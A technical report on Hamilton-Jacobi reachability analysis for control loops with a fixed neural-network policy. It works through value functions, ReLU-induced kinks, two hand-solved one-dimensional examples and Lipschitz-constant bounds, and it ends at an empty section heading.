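# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability of control loops with a fixed neural network policy

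## What changes in the equation when the controller is fixed

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method in control theory for finding the states from which a moving system can end in failure, such as the positions and speeds from which a robot hits a wall or an aircraft leaves the runway. The method solves a partial differential equation to assign a number to every state, and the sign of that number separates safe states from unsafe ones. The usual form also optimizes over the control, so it finds both the best possible controller and the states from which no controller could prevent failure. But many control loops already have a controller, often a trained neural network that the engineers mean to keep, and the engineers want to know from which states that network leads to failure. Putting the network into the equation removes the maximization over the control, and most of the differences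 between this version of the method and the usual one follow from that change.

Simulation, the obvious alternative to reachability analysis, checks only one trajectory at a time, while a reachable set covers a whole group at once (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005, *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*).

### The equation with a free control

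The state x is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes the system at one instant. Its rate of change depends on the state itself, on the control input u and on a disturbance d, which stands for anything the controller does not choose, such as wind:

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

The state of a car rolling toward a wall consists of its distance s from the wall and its speed v. The brakes supply a deceleration u between 0 and 5 m/s², and a slope or gust adds an acceleration d between −1 and 1 m/s². Until the car stops, ṡ = −v and v̇ = −u + d.

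A starting state, a control signal and a disturbance signal must together produce exactly one trajectory, whose state at time τ is written ξ(τ). Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, list conditions that guarantee this: the inputs come from closed and bounded sets, f is continuous and grows at most linearly with the state, and f is Lipschitz in x on every bounded region. The last condition means that, within each region, the change in f is at most a constant, the Lipschitz constant, times the change in x.

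The failure set contains the states to avoid, which are exactly those where a function l(x) is zero or negative. Usually l is the signed distance, which is the distance to the failure set for a state outside it and minus the distance to the set's boundary for a state inside. For the car, l is s.

Safety from time t to T then depends on the smallest value that l takes along the trajectory. A single violation makes this value zero or negative, even if the system later leaves the failure set (Paudel and Borquez, 2026, *Estimation-Aware Reachability*). The states from which the disturbance can force a violation form the backward reachable tube. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this tube from the backward reachable set, which contains the states that lead into the failure set at exactly time T. If only the state at T counted, a controller could count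 as safe even if it drove the system into the failure set and out again before T. Mitchell and colleagues ruled this out in their proof by letting the disturbance freeze the motion when the control would drive the system back out.

The value function V is the closest approach when the control does its best and the disturbance its worst:

V(x, t) = inf over δ, sup over u, of min over τ in [t, T] of l(ξ(τ))

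Here inf and sup are the minimum and maximum (or their limits, where no best choice exists), and δ is a non-anticipative strategy, a rule that lets the disturbance depend on past and present control but not on future control. Real disturbances such as wind don't respond to the controller, but Bansal and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that, among all possible disturbances, one will happen to be the worst for whatever control the system applies.

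In this report, the tube consists of the states with V ≤ 0, and these states are unsafe. Other papers use different conventions, so a reader comparing two published plots should first check which side of V = 0 is unsafe in each. In the reach-avoid problems of *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026), V ≤ 0 marks the states from which the controller reaches a goal without touching an obstacle. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Avoid BRT" (BRT for backward reachable tube) for the safe states.

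An equation for V comes from looking one short time step ε ahead. The closest approach over the whole horizon is either the present distance or the closest approach over the time that remains, whichever is smaller:

V(x, t) ≈ min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x + εf, t + ε) }

To first order, V(x + εf, t + ε) equals V + ε(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f), where ∇V is the gradient, the vector of slopes of V in each state variable. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides leaves zero on the left and, on the right, the smaller of l − V and ε times a rate. Dividing that second entry by the positive number ε does not affect whether the smaller of the two is zero. In the limit this gives the standard equation:

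min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

H = max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d)

The product ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes because the system moves. The Hamiltonian, H, is that rate under the best control and the worst disturbance. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state. It is never negative, because as time passes the system has less time left in which to fail. The difference l − V is also never negative, because the closest approach cannot exceed the present distance.

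At least one of the two entries is therefore zero at every state and time. If the closest approach still lies ahead, V is smaller than l, the first entry is zero, and V stays constant along the worst-case trajectory. If the system is at its closest approach now, V equals l. Li and colleagues note that this form of the equation accounts for cases where the system reaches the target at any time within the horizon. At T no time remains, so V is the present distance, and the computation runs backward from there.

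### Putting the policy in

A policy π maps the state to a control input. With u = π(x), the set of available controls shrinks to a single value at each state, and the maximum over a single value is that value. The Hamiltonian becomes

H_π = min over d of ∇V·f(x, π(x), d)

and nothing else in the equation changes. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, make this substitution for controllers that act on an estimate of the state. They chain sensor, estimator and controller into one function, so that only the disturbance and the estimation error remain as inputs.

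Besides being convenient, fixing the controller makes estimation error easier to handle. The standard theory assumes that the control responds to the true state, and dropping that assumption while the control remains free changes the game. Paudel and Borquez keep the control free, so they have to enlarge the state with the estimate and its covariance, which adds up to n(n + 1)/2 further variables when n quantities are uncertain. A fixed controller's response to each estimate is already set, so the error can enter as one more disturbance.

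How hard the remaining minimization is depends on where the disturbance acts. Suppose it simply adds to the motion, so that f = a(x) + B(x)u + C(x)d, and each component dᵢ lies between −Dᵢ and Dᵢ. Then the minimum has a closed form:

H_π = ∇V·(a + Bπ(x)) − Σᵢ Dᵢ |(Cᵀ∇V)ᵢ|

However complicated the network is, it needs only one evaluation at x. But if its input contains an error, the minimization covers every output the network might produce over a range of inputs, and the function to minimize need not be convex. For neural networks, Lin and colleagues use a lower bound on the Hamiltonian rather than its exact value, which makes the result conservative.

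In the car example, suppose the policy brakes at a constant 2.5 m/s², half the brakes' maximum. A network would vary the braking, but a constant simplifies the arithmetic. The worst disturbance pushes the car forward at 1 m/s², leaving a net deceleration of 1.5 m/s². Given enough time to stop, the car travels v²/3 metres, so V = s − v²/3. Its gradient is (1, −2v/3), and ∇V·f = −v + (2v/3)(2.5 − d). The minimum over d is zero, at d = 1, as the equation requires. At 10 m/s, the tube contains every distance up to about 33 metres.

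### Advection along simulated trajectories

Without a disturbance there is nothing left to optimize, and H is just ∇V·f(x, π(x)). Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, work with this form. Wherever V is below l, the equation reads

∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, π(x)) = 0

which is the linear advection equation, the same one that describes dye carried by a current. Here the current is the velocity field of the closed loop, meaning the system with its policy in place. The problem as a whole is not quite linear, because l still caps V.

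Advection equations have a standard method of solution. One looks for characteristics, curves along which the partial differential equation turns into an ordinary one. In this case they are the trajectories of the closed loop: by the chain rule, V changes along ξ at the rate ∂V/∂t + ∇V·f, which is zero until the closest approach. Hence

V(x, t) = min over τ in [t, T] of l(ξ(τ))

and this is what one simulation from x would return if it kept track of the smallest l on the way.

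Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, take the formula at its word. They study robot motions learned from human demonstrations, in which a velocity field leads the robot to a target point, and they obtain V from rollouts without solving any partial differential equation. They even get an infinite horizon out of a finite simulation. If the motion converges exponentially, the robot is within a distance η of its target after the time

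T_fin = (2/α) ln( √(c₂/c₁) ‖x₀ − x_target‖ / η )

where α is the rate of convergence and c₁ and c₂ come from the function that proves stability. If no obstacle lies within η of the target, the robot cannot collide after T_fin, so a simulation up to that time settles whether the state is safe. The smallest distance itself may still shrink later, but it cannot reach zero for a robot that has been safe until then.

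Without a disturbance, simulating from each grid point gives the same V over a region, and the same tube boundary, as solving the partial differential equation. The computation needed to solve the equation on a grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, whereas finding the value at one state takes a single rollout in any dimension. The equation is much more useful when there is a disturbance. The relevant trajectory is then the one under the worst disturbance, which depends on ∇V, and ∇V is unknown until the problem is solved. A simulation with a guessed disturbance gives only an upper bound on V, so it can prove that a state is unsafe but not that it is safe.

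### One player instead of two

In the standard Hamiltonian, the maximum over the control is outside the minimum over the disturbance, so the disturbance is chosen in response to the control. Reversing the order can change the result. Both orders give the same result under the Isaacs condition, which Li and colleagues assume when they state the equation. A short note by CMU Intent Lab explains that the order does not matter in the common case of separable dynamics, which are a sum of one term in the state, one in the state and control, and one in the state and disturbance. The car's dynamics have this form.

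The order in which the inputs are chosen can matter, for example when ẋ = |u − d|, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and V increases with slope 1 in x. If d is chosen after u, it can equal u, and V changes at rate 0. If u is chosen after d, the best disturbance is d = 0, the best control is then 1 or −1, and the rate is 1. With a fixed policy, only d remains to be chosen, so order no longer matters and the rate is the minimum over d of |π(x) − d|, which is 0.

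Fixing the policy also removes a compromise that Mitchell and colleagues had to make. They were interested in systems under state feedback, where the control depends on the current state, but found state feedback hard to express as a partial differential equation. They instead gave the disturbance the small advantage of a non-anticipative strategy, knowing that any resulting error would make the tube too large. A policy π(x) is state feedback by construction, so the closed-loop equation represents it exactly. The treatment of the disturbance is still pessimistic, because its worst-case value may jump from one instant to the next. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this may be excessive for a parameter that is unknown but constant, such as a vehicle's mass.

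### The fixed-policy tube contains the optimal one

Suppose a state lies in the tube of the free-control problem. Then the disturbance can defeat every control, and so it can defeat the control that π produces. The state therefore lies in the tube of the fixed policy too. The Hamiltonians lead to the same conclusion, since for any vector p

max over u of min over d of p·f(x, u, d) ≥ min over d of p·f(x, π(x), d)

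and a lower Hamiltonian gives a lower value function. Choi and colleagues prove a theorem of this type for a Hamiltonian that they bound from below with trajectory data, and they conclude that the safe set they compute lies inside the true one. Here the conclusion is V_π ≤ V_opt, where V_opt is the value function with a free control. The argument needs π(x) to be an admissible input. If a network can command more than the actuators deliver, the clipping has to be part of π.

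The gap between the tubes contains the states that are unsafe under the policy but safe under optimal control. Without a disturbance, the car at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop with full brakes and 20 metres under the half-braking policy. From 15 metres away, V_opt is 5 and V_π is −5, so the car collides under the policy but would stop with 5 metres to spare under full braking.

The inclusion above is guaranteed only when the fixed controller is compared with the optimal control. Chakraborty and Bansal computed two tubes for a taxiing aircraft, one with its vision network and one with the same steering rule and perfect perception, and found that the perfect-perception tube lay strictly inside the other. They describe this as expected. It is plausible but not guaranteed, because the steering rule is not optimal even with perfect perception, and a perception error could happen to turn the aircraft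 away from the runway's edge.

Readers who know set propagation, the family of verifiers that push boxes or polytopes through the network step by step, may remember the inclusion the other way round because that field uses the names differently. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) recounts that earlier work there used "backward reachable set" for the states that reach the target under at least one admissible control, and "backward projection set" for those that the given network leads to the target. The policy's tube lies between two other sets. The states from which every control fails form the smallest set, then come the states from which π fails, and the states from which some control fails form the largest. For the car at 10 m/s with a horizon of five seconds and no disturbance, the three sets extend to 10, 20 and 50 metres, the last being the distance covered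 without braking.

### No safer control comes with the solution

When the control is free, the gradient of V also gives a controller, which applies the u that maximizes H at each state. Bansal and colleagues present this controller as one of the two products of the analysis, along with the safe set. The fixed-policy equation has no maximum over u, so it gives no controller. It still gives the disturbance that minimizes H, and from a state inside the tube that disturbance is a concrete counterexample.

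The two value functions also give different safety guarantees. Outside the free-control tube, a safe control exists, and the system stays safe if it applies that control whenever it reaches the boundary. With the policy fixed, the loop stays safe over the horizon without intervention from any state outside the fixed-policy tube. Someone approving a finished controller wants the second guarantee, but it holds only for one set of weights and no longer applies once the network is retrained.

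To turn V_π into a correction, a designer has to give the system an input again. Vats and colleagues do so by adding a velocity u to the learned motion, ẋ = f(x) + u, and choosing the smallest u that satisfies

∇V·(f(x) + u) + kV ≥ 0

for a positive constant k. The condition limits how fast V may fall as it nears zero. Along an undisturbed trajectory with V > 0 their infinite-horizon V never falls, so the correction stays at zero until something pushes the robot off course. The extra safety comes from the added input, and a system that cannot apply it gains nothing.

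### Kinks in the value function and in the network

V usually has kinks. The closest approach may switch from one obstacle to another between neighbouring states, and the slope of V jumps at the switch. ∇V does not exist there, so the equation has no literal meaning. If the equation only has to hold where V is smooth, it has too many solutions. Crandall, Ishii and Lions, in *User's Guide to Viscosity Solutions of Second Order Partial Differential Equations*, give the example (w′)² − 1 = 0, which both |x| and −|x| satisfy everywhere except at zero.

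The definition of a viscosity solution resolves this with a test at the kink, which replaces the missing slope with the slopes of smooth functions that touch the graph there. With the equation written as F = 0, every smooth function that touches from above must give F ≤ 0, and every one that touches from below must give F ≥ 0. The function |x| fails because the constant function 0 touches it from below at the origin with slope 0, which gives F = −1. The function −|x| passes because no smooth function touches it from below at the origin, and those that touch from above have slopes between −1 and 1, which give F ≤ 0. Reversing the sign of the equation makes |x| pass.

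The name "viscosity solution" refers to an older method that added a small diffusion term, a "viscosity", and let it shrink to zero. Multiplying the reachability equation by −1 gives it the form max{F, w − g} = 0, where g is a given function. Crandall and colleagues list this form among their examples as an obstacle problem. For an equivalent form of the equation, Mitchell and colleagues proved that the tube is exactly the set of states where the viscosity solution is zero or negative, and that the solution is continuous everywhere.

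A neural network adds its own kinks. Many networks alternate affine maps (a matrix product plus a constant) with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z). The resulting policy π is continuous and piecewise affine. It is affine within each of a set of flat-bordered regions of the state space, and its slope can jump from one region to the next. The closed-loop velocity f(x, π(x), d) inherits these jumps.

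The theory allows the kinks in a ReLU policy because it requires f to be Lipschitz in the state, not differentiable. Fixing the controller does make one condition stricter. With a free control, the conditions of Hirsch and colleagues require f only to be continuous in u. Once u = π(x), a change in the state also changes the control, so f should be Lipschitz in u as well. If f has Lipschitz constants L_x in the state and L_u in the control, and the network has constant L_π, the closed loop has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_x + L_u·L_π. A ReLU network always has a finite L_π, though it may be large. A policy that jumps, such as one that picks the highest-scoring command from a short list, has no finite L_π, so the theory no longer guarantees a single trajectory from each state.

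## A one-dimensional loop with a ReLU controller, solved by hand

A loop with one state variable and one rectified linear unit is small enough to solve completely, and it already shows much of what a network does to the value function. In example 1 the loop is

ẋ = u + d, with π(x) = 1 + max(0, x)

Here x can stand for the position in metres of a cart on a track, and u for the velocity the controller commands. The cart fails if it reaches x = 1, so l(x) = 1 − x. The horizon T is one second. The controller always drives the cart toward the failure set, and speeds it up once it has passed x = 0.

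### The value function in three pieces

Suppose first that d = 0. The cart never turns back, so its closest approach comes at the end of the horizon, and V is 1 minus the final position. Let s = T − t be the time left. To the left of 0 the ReLU outputs zero and the cart moves at 1 m/s. To the right of 0 it obeys ẋ = 1 + x, which takes it from x to (1 + x)·exp(s) − 1 in a time s. A cart that starts between −s and 0 first needs a time −x to reach 0 and then speeds up for the remaining s + x. V therefore has three pieces:

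V = 1 − x − s, for x ≤ −s

V = 2 − exp(s + x), for −s ≤ x ≤ 0

V = 2 − (1 + x)·exp(s), for x ≥ 0

Each piece satisfies the advection equation. In the middle piece, V rises with t at the rate exp(s + x), because s shrinks as t grows, and V falls with x at the same rate. The velocity there is 1, so the two terms cancel.

With the full second left, V is zero where exp(1 + x) = 2, so x = ln 2 − 1 ≈ −0.307. A cart starting there takes 0.307 seconds to reach 0 and the remaining 0.693 seconds to reach 1.

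Now let a disturbance add up to 0.1 m/s in either direction. V falls as x grows, so the worst disturbance is d = 0.1 everywhere, and the Hamiltonian becomes

H_π = ∂V/∂x · (1.1 + max(0, x))

From 0, the cart now reaches the failure set after ln(2.1/1.1) ≈ 0.647 seconds. That leaves 0.353 seconds to reach 0, in which the cart covers 0.389 metres at 1.1 m/s, so the tube's boundary moves to about −0.389. A cart at −0.35 lies between the old boundary and the new one. An undisturbed simulation from there ends about 0.08 metres short of the failure set, but the worst disturbance carries the cart about 0.08 metres into it.

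If the control may take any value in [−1, 3], a range that contains the policy's commands for every x up to 2, the tube is just the failure set, x ≥ 1. From any position below 1, the command u = −1 moves the cart away from the failure set at 0.9 m/s or more, whatever the disturbance. The cart is therefore closest to the failure set at the start, and V_opt = 1 − x. This means that every state from −0.389 up to 1 is unsafe only because of the controller. V_opt also satisfies the equation, since ∂V/∂t is zero, H is 0.9 and l − V is zero, which makes the smaller of the two entries zero.

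### Unique trajectories and the slope of V

All of this assumes that each starting state has exactly one trajectory for a given disturbance. A short argument proves this for a Lipschitz policy and also bounds how steep V can become.

The argument starts from the closed loop's bound, L ≤ L_x + L_u·L_π, which follows from changing the state first and the control afterwards:

|f(x, π(x), d) − f(y, π(y), d)| ≤ |f(x, π(x), d) − f(y, π(x), d)| + |f(y, π(x), d) − f(y, π(y), d)|

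The first term on the right is at most L_x·|x − y|. The second is at most L_u·L_π·|x − y|, because the control changes by at most L_π·|x − y|. In example 1, L_x is 0 and the other two constants are 1, so L = 1.

Next, let two trajectories run under the same disturbance signal, and let r be the distance between them. It grows at a rate of at most L·r, so by Grönwall's inequality

r(τ) ≤ r(t)·exp(L(τ − t))

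If the two start at the same state, r(t) is zero and they never separate, so the solution is unique. Continuity of the velocity would not be enough to guarantee this. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) gives the example ẋ = √|x|, where a system can stay at 0 for any length of time and then leave. Because the velocity jumps when the disturbance does, Hirsch and colleagues use Carathéodory solutions, which are continuous trajectories that obey the equation at almost every instant.

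The trajectory also has to exist for the whole horizon. A ReLU network's output grows at most linearly with its input, but the dynamics can multiply that output by the state. With ẋ = x·u and π(x) = max(0, x), a system that starts at x = 1 follows ẋ = x² and reaches infinity after one second. Clipping the command to what an actuator can deliver prevents this in this example.

The same inequality bounds the slope of V. If two trajectories are a distance r apart, their values of l differ by at most L_l·r, where L_l is the Lipschitz constant of l. The smallest values along the two trajectories then differ by no more than the largest such difference. This is true for every disturbance signal, so it is also true in the worst case:

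|V(x, t) − V(y, t)| ≤ L_l·exp(L(T − t))·|x − y|

Example 1 attains this bound. With one second left, the right-hand factor is e ≈ 2.72, and V has slope −e at every x ≥ 0. At the tube's boundary the slope is only −2, because the cart spends part of its time in a region where neighbouring carts stay the same distance apart.

Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, use the same argument for an infinite horizon, where exp(LT) would grow without bound. They multiply future values by exp(−γt). If γ is larger than the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, the discount outweighs the growth, so their value function has a finite Lipschitz constant and, by Rademacher's theorem, is differentiable almost everywhere. The discount rate does not change the boundary of their set. Tang, Tran and Zhang (2023), in *Policy Iteration for the Deterministic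 Control Problems*, find a constant of the form C·exp(CT) for costs that add up over time under a fixed Lipschitz policy, though this regularity can be lost under repeated policy improvement.

If a simulation shows that V is positive at a state, every state closer than V divided by the Lipschitz constant of V is safe too. In example 1, V is 1 at x = −1 and the constant is e, so a single run from there proves safety up to 1/e ≈ 0.37 metres away, as far as x ≈ −0.63. The true boundary is at −0.307, so the run proves safety for about half of the distance to it.

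### Where the kinks in V come from

In example 1, V has no kink at 0 even though the policy does. With one second left, the slopes of V's three pieces are −1, −exp(1 + x) and −e. These slopes agree where the pieces meet, at x = −1 and x = 0, so only the second derivative jumps there.

This holds for ReLU policies in general, provided that the trajectory crosses the kink at non-zero speed. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Saltation Matrices*, explain the tool that shows it. A saltation matrix Ξ converts a small difference between two neighbouring trajectories just before a switch in the dynamics into the difference just after. If the state itself does not jump and the switch happens on a fixed surface g(x) = 0, their formula reduces to

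Ξ = I + (F₊ − F₋)·∇gᵀ / (∇gᵀF₋)

where I is the identity matrix, and F₋ and F₊ are the velocities just before and just after the switch. The second term is there because the neighbour reaches the surface slightly earlier or later, and for that short time the two trajectories move at different velocities. The switching surface of a ReLU is its activation boundary, where its input passes through zero. Its output is zero there on both sides, so the closed-loop velocity is continuous, F₊ equals F₋, and Ξ is the identity. Small differences pass through unchanged.

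Between crossings, small differences in state grow or shrink according to the slopes of the current region, and the time spent in each region varies continuously with the starting state. The flow, the map from a starting state to the state a given time later, is therefore once continuously differentiable. In example 1, its slope stays at 1 while the state is left of 0, then grows by a factor of exp(s + x) during the time spent to the right.

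The formula fails for grazing contact, where the trajectory touches the surface without crossing it and the denominator is zero. Kong and colleagues exclude this case. They also exclude the simultaneous crossing of several surfaces, for which they recommend the Bouligand derivative, a set of composed saltation matrices. For a ReLU policy all those matrices are identities, so a corner where activation boundaries meet causes no problem if the trajectory crosses each boundary at non-zero speed. A momentary touch causes no problem either, because the difference in slope between the two sides matters only while the trajectory is very close to the surface, and that interval shrinks to zero as the neighbouring trajectories get closer.

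A ReLU can cause a kink in the flow only if the trajectory stays on the activation boundary for some time. This happens in example 1 if we drop the constant 1. With π(x) = max(0, x) and no disturbance, a cart that starts at or to the left of 0 stands still, while one that starts to the right follows x·exp(s). With one second left, the slope of V jumps at 0 from −1 to −e. In more dimensions, a trajectory that runs along an activation boundary has the same effect.

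Most other kinks in V would be there with a perfectly smooth controller:

- The function l may have them already, for instance where the nearest obstacle changes.
- The minimum over time creates a kink where two moments tie for the closest approach and the flow gives them different slopes.
- The worst disturbance may switch direction. Take ẋ = d with |d| ≤ 0.1 and l = 1 − x², which is smooth. The worst disturbance pushes outward on either side of 0, so V = 1 − (|x| + 0.1s)², with a kink at 0.

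### A steep controller

In example 2 the policy is π(x) = clip(10x, −1, 1), which means 10x cut off at −1 and 1. Two ReLUs are enough to build it:

π(x) = max(0, 10x + 1) − max(0, 10x − 1) − 1

The failure set is still x ≥ 1, there is no disturbance, and the horizon is two seconds. A cart that starts at exactly 0 stays there. A cart that starts slightly to the right follows ẋ = 10x until it reaches 0.1, then covers the last 0.9 metres at 1 m/s. To fail exactly at the end of the horizon, it must spend the first 1.1 seconds following ẋ = 10x, during which its distance from 0 grows by a factor of exp(11), about 60,000. The tube's boundary is therefore at 0.1·exp(−11) ≈ 1.7×10⁻⁶ metres. V drops from 1 at the origin to 0 at the boundary, over less than two thousandths of a millimetre, and its slope at the boundary is −exp(11).

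The general bound on the slope of V for this loop is exp(10·2), or about 4.9×10⁸. V reaches this slope only between 0 and 2×10⁻¹⁰ metres, where carts stay in the steep part for the full two seconds. The actual exponent is the sum, over the regions a cart passes through, of the loop's local slope times the time spent there. At the boundary this is 10·1.1 + 0·0.9 = 11, which makes the slope of V about 8,000 times smaller than the bound.

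V also has a kink at 0, with slope −1 on the left and −exp(20) on the right. The activation boundaries are at −0.1 and 0.1, so no ReLU switches at 0. The kink comes from taking the minimum over time. A cart that starts to the left of 0 retreats, so it is closest at the start, while one that starts to the right is closest at the end.

V is so steep that it is hard to infer anything about one state from another. The certificate from a single run at 0 now extends only 2×10⁻⁹ metres, and no practical grid would resolve the ramp. The position of the boundary is not especially sensitive to disturbances, however, because even a large change in V near the boundary moves its zero only slightly when V is this steep. A disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s moves the boundary to about −0.01, a shift of one centimetre, compared with eight centimetres in example 1.

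Reversing the controller's sign shows how pessimistic the general bound can be. With π(x) = −clip(10x, −1, 1), L is still 10 and the bound is still exp(20), yet neighbouring carts never move apart and the slope of V never exceeds 1. A finer measure than L is the one-sided Lipschitz condition, which Cortés uses to prove uniqueness:

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≤ M·|x − y|²

F is the closed-loop velocity. The left side is the rate at which half the squared distance between two trajectories changes, so r grows by at most a factor of exp(M(τ − t)), and M can replace L in the bound on V. For the reversed controller, M is 0. A network's ordinary Lipschitz constant does not show whether the controller pulls trajectories together or drives them apart.

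Trained policies can be as abrupt as the controller in example 2. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained networks to swing a pendulum upright with a torque of at most 1 N·m. The unconstrained policy had sharp boundaries at which the torque changed sign, as might be expected, since the optimal policy for this task is known to be non-smooth. But a delay of 0.1 seconds, or an adversarial measurement error of size 0.11, stopped this policy from holding the pendulum upright. A second network, built so that its Lipschitz constant could not exceed 4, kept the pendulum upright in either case. Its final reward was −157, compared with −153 for the unconstrained policy, but lowering the limit to 3 harmed performance.

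In robotics, *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) defines a similar constraint as a cap on how sensitive the policy's output is to its input. It notes that policies with random outputs are usually trained with a gradient penalty instead. This penalty flattens the policy where the training data lie, but it does not guarantee a bound elsewhere.

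### From a steep ramp to a jump

With a larger gain k in place of the 10 in example 2, the boundary is at exp(−(k + 1))/k, and the slope of V there is −exp(k + 1). As k grows, the policy approaches sign(x), which is −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right. V approaches 1 − x on the left and −1 − x on the right, so its limit jumps from 1 to −1 at the origin. The limiting policy is not Lipschitz, so the theory no longer guarantees that V is continuous.

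Solutions are not unique either. Filippov defined motion under a discontinuous policy by replacing the velocity at each state with the set of limiting velocities around that state and their weighted averages. A Filippov solution is a trajectory whose velocity belongs to this set at almost every instant. For sign(x), the set at 0 is the interval from −1 to 1. Of the three solutions Cortés lists that start at 0, one moves left, one stays and one moves right. A cart could also wait at 0 and leave later, so its closest approach within two seconds can have any value from −1 to 1.

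A safety analysis has to assume the worst of these, so 0 is in the tube. In effect, the command becomes part of the disturbance wherever the policy doesn't determine a single value. Taking the limit of the steep ramps instead would exclude 0, because a cart at exactly 0 stays there for every finite gain. The two results differ only at a single point here, but in higher dimensions they can differ on a surface.

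Not every jump in a policy has these consequences. They depend on the velocities on the two sides:

- If both point toward the switching surface, as with −sign(x), trajectories reach it and slide along it. The one-sided condition holds for −sign(x) with M = 0, and each state has one Filippov solution.
- If one points toward the surface and the other away, trajectories cross. For a cart that jumps from 1 to 2 m/s at 0, the saltation formula gives Ξ = 2. Neighbouring carts end up twice as far apart, so V has kinks but no jump.
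- If neither points toward it, solutions can split. According to *On the stability of boundary equilibria in Filippov systems* (2021), uniqueness forward in time can fail only if a solution reaches such a point.

Networks that pick the highest-scoring command from a list are discontinuous in this way, because the control jumps wherever the two best scores tie. Barbara and colleagues trained networks of this type to play the video game Pong, where the paddle has only a few possible movements. Bounding the network's Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores change, but the command still jumps. The bound does give a minimum distance to the nearest jump. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) applies a known certificate for classifiers, which guarantees that if the best score leads by m and the scores have Lipschitz constant L, the choice cannot change within a distance of m/(√2·L).

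Digital controllers avoid part of the difficulty because they measure the state at fixed instants and hold the command constant between them. Cortés calls the resulting trajectories sample-and-hold solutions. If f is Lipschitz and there is a rule for ties, each starting state has exactly one such solution. But two carts on opposite sides of a switching surface at a sampling instant still receive different commands, so V can be discontinuous.

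### Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant

For examples 1 and 2, the formula gives the Lipschitz constant directly. Computing it exactly for larger networks is NP-hard, so analyses use upper bounds instead. A lower estimate, such as the steepest slope found by a search, is easier to compute but unsound, because the network may be steeper elsewhere.

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. It holds because a matrix stretches a vector by at most its norm and a ReLU does not stretch distances. In example 2, the first layer is the column (10, 10), with norm 10√2, and the second is the row (1, −1), with norm √2. The bound is therefore 20, twice the true constant. It is too large because the first layer moves both ReLU inputs in the same direction, but the second layer responds most strongly when the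 ReLU outputs move in opposite directions.

A better method uses more of what is known about the ReLU. If its input changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. Now let x change by δ in example 2, and let b₁ and b₂ be the changes in the two ReLU outputs. Expanding the brackets confirms that

100δ² − (b₁ − b₂)² = (10δ − b₁ − b₂)² + 2b₁(10δ − b₁) + 2b₂(10δ − b₂)

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the change in the command, b₁ − b₂, is at most 10|δ|. This proves that the constant is exactly 10.

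LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and others published in 2019, finds such identities automatically. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it writes the limits on the activation's slope as quadratic constraints and minimizes the bound with a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem in which a matrix must have no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. The program searches for multipliers like the two 2s above. The original method also allowed multipliers that couple different neurons, but counterexamples have since shown that version to be unsound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by keeping one multiplier per neuron, and still gets tighter bounds than the product of norms.

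LipSDP requires a lot of computation for deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani split its large semidefinite program into a sequence of small ones, so that computation grows linearly with depth, and they bound the Lipschitz constant over a chosen ball of inputs instead of the whole space. They work out, layer by layer, which values each neuron's input can take on that ball. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive and slope 0 if it stays negative, so only the slopes of neurons whose input might change sign remain uncertain.

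Local bounds can be far smaller than the product of norms. For one 30-layer test network with 128 neurons per layer, the product was 3.07×10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre of the ball was 0.0015, about 2×10¹³ times smaller. The paper's most accurate local bound fell sharply once the ball's radius reached 1/25, and it approached 0.0015 on smaller balls. Few control policies have 30 layers, so a more relevant case is the paper's digit classifier, which has three hidden layers and was trained to have small slopes. Its product bound was 236, and local bounds made the certified distances about six times larger on average.

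Loose bounds also hinder training. Spectral normalization, the standard way to enforce a Lipschitz limit, fixes the norm of every layer, which may leave the network much flatter than the limit allows. In the Pong experiments of Barbara and colleagues, networks trained this way never learned to win with a limit of 20 or less, but a layer design based on the same quadratic constraints as LipSDP produced a winning policy with a limit of 10.

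The looseness matters even more for reachability, because the constant appears in an exponent. Doubling L squares exp(LT). In example 2, the product bound turns exp(20) into exp(40), and the region that a single run can certify shrinks from 2×10⁻⁹ metres to 4×10⁻¹⁸ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. If a policy had the classifier's bound of 236 and acted on the velocity with L_u = 1, exp(LT) would be about 10¹⁰² after one second. Even if the constant were six times smaller, exp(LT) would be about 10¹⁷.

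Local bounds are more useful when applied along the trajectory. Example 2 has slope 10 in one region and 0 in the next, and adding up slope times duration gave the exponent 11 instead of 20. Doing the same for a trained network requires knowing which regions the trajectories pass through and for how long, which is itself a reachability problem. Solving the equation for V doesn't require these bounds, since the equation uses only the network's output at each state. The bounds are needed to prove something about the states between the computed ones.

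## A ground robot and a drone with learned dynamics and a learned policy

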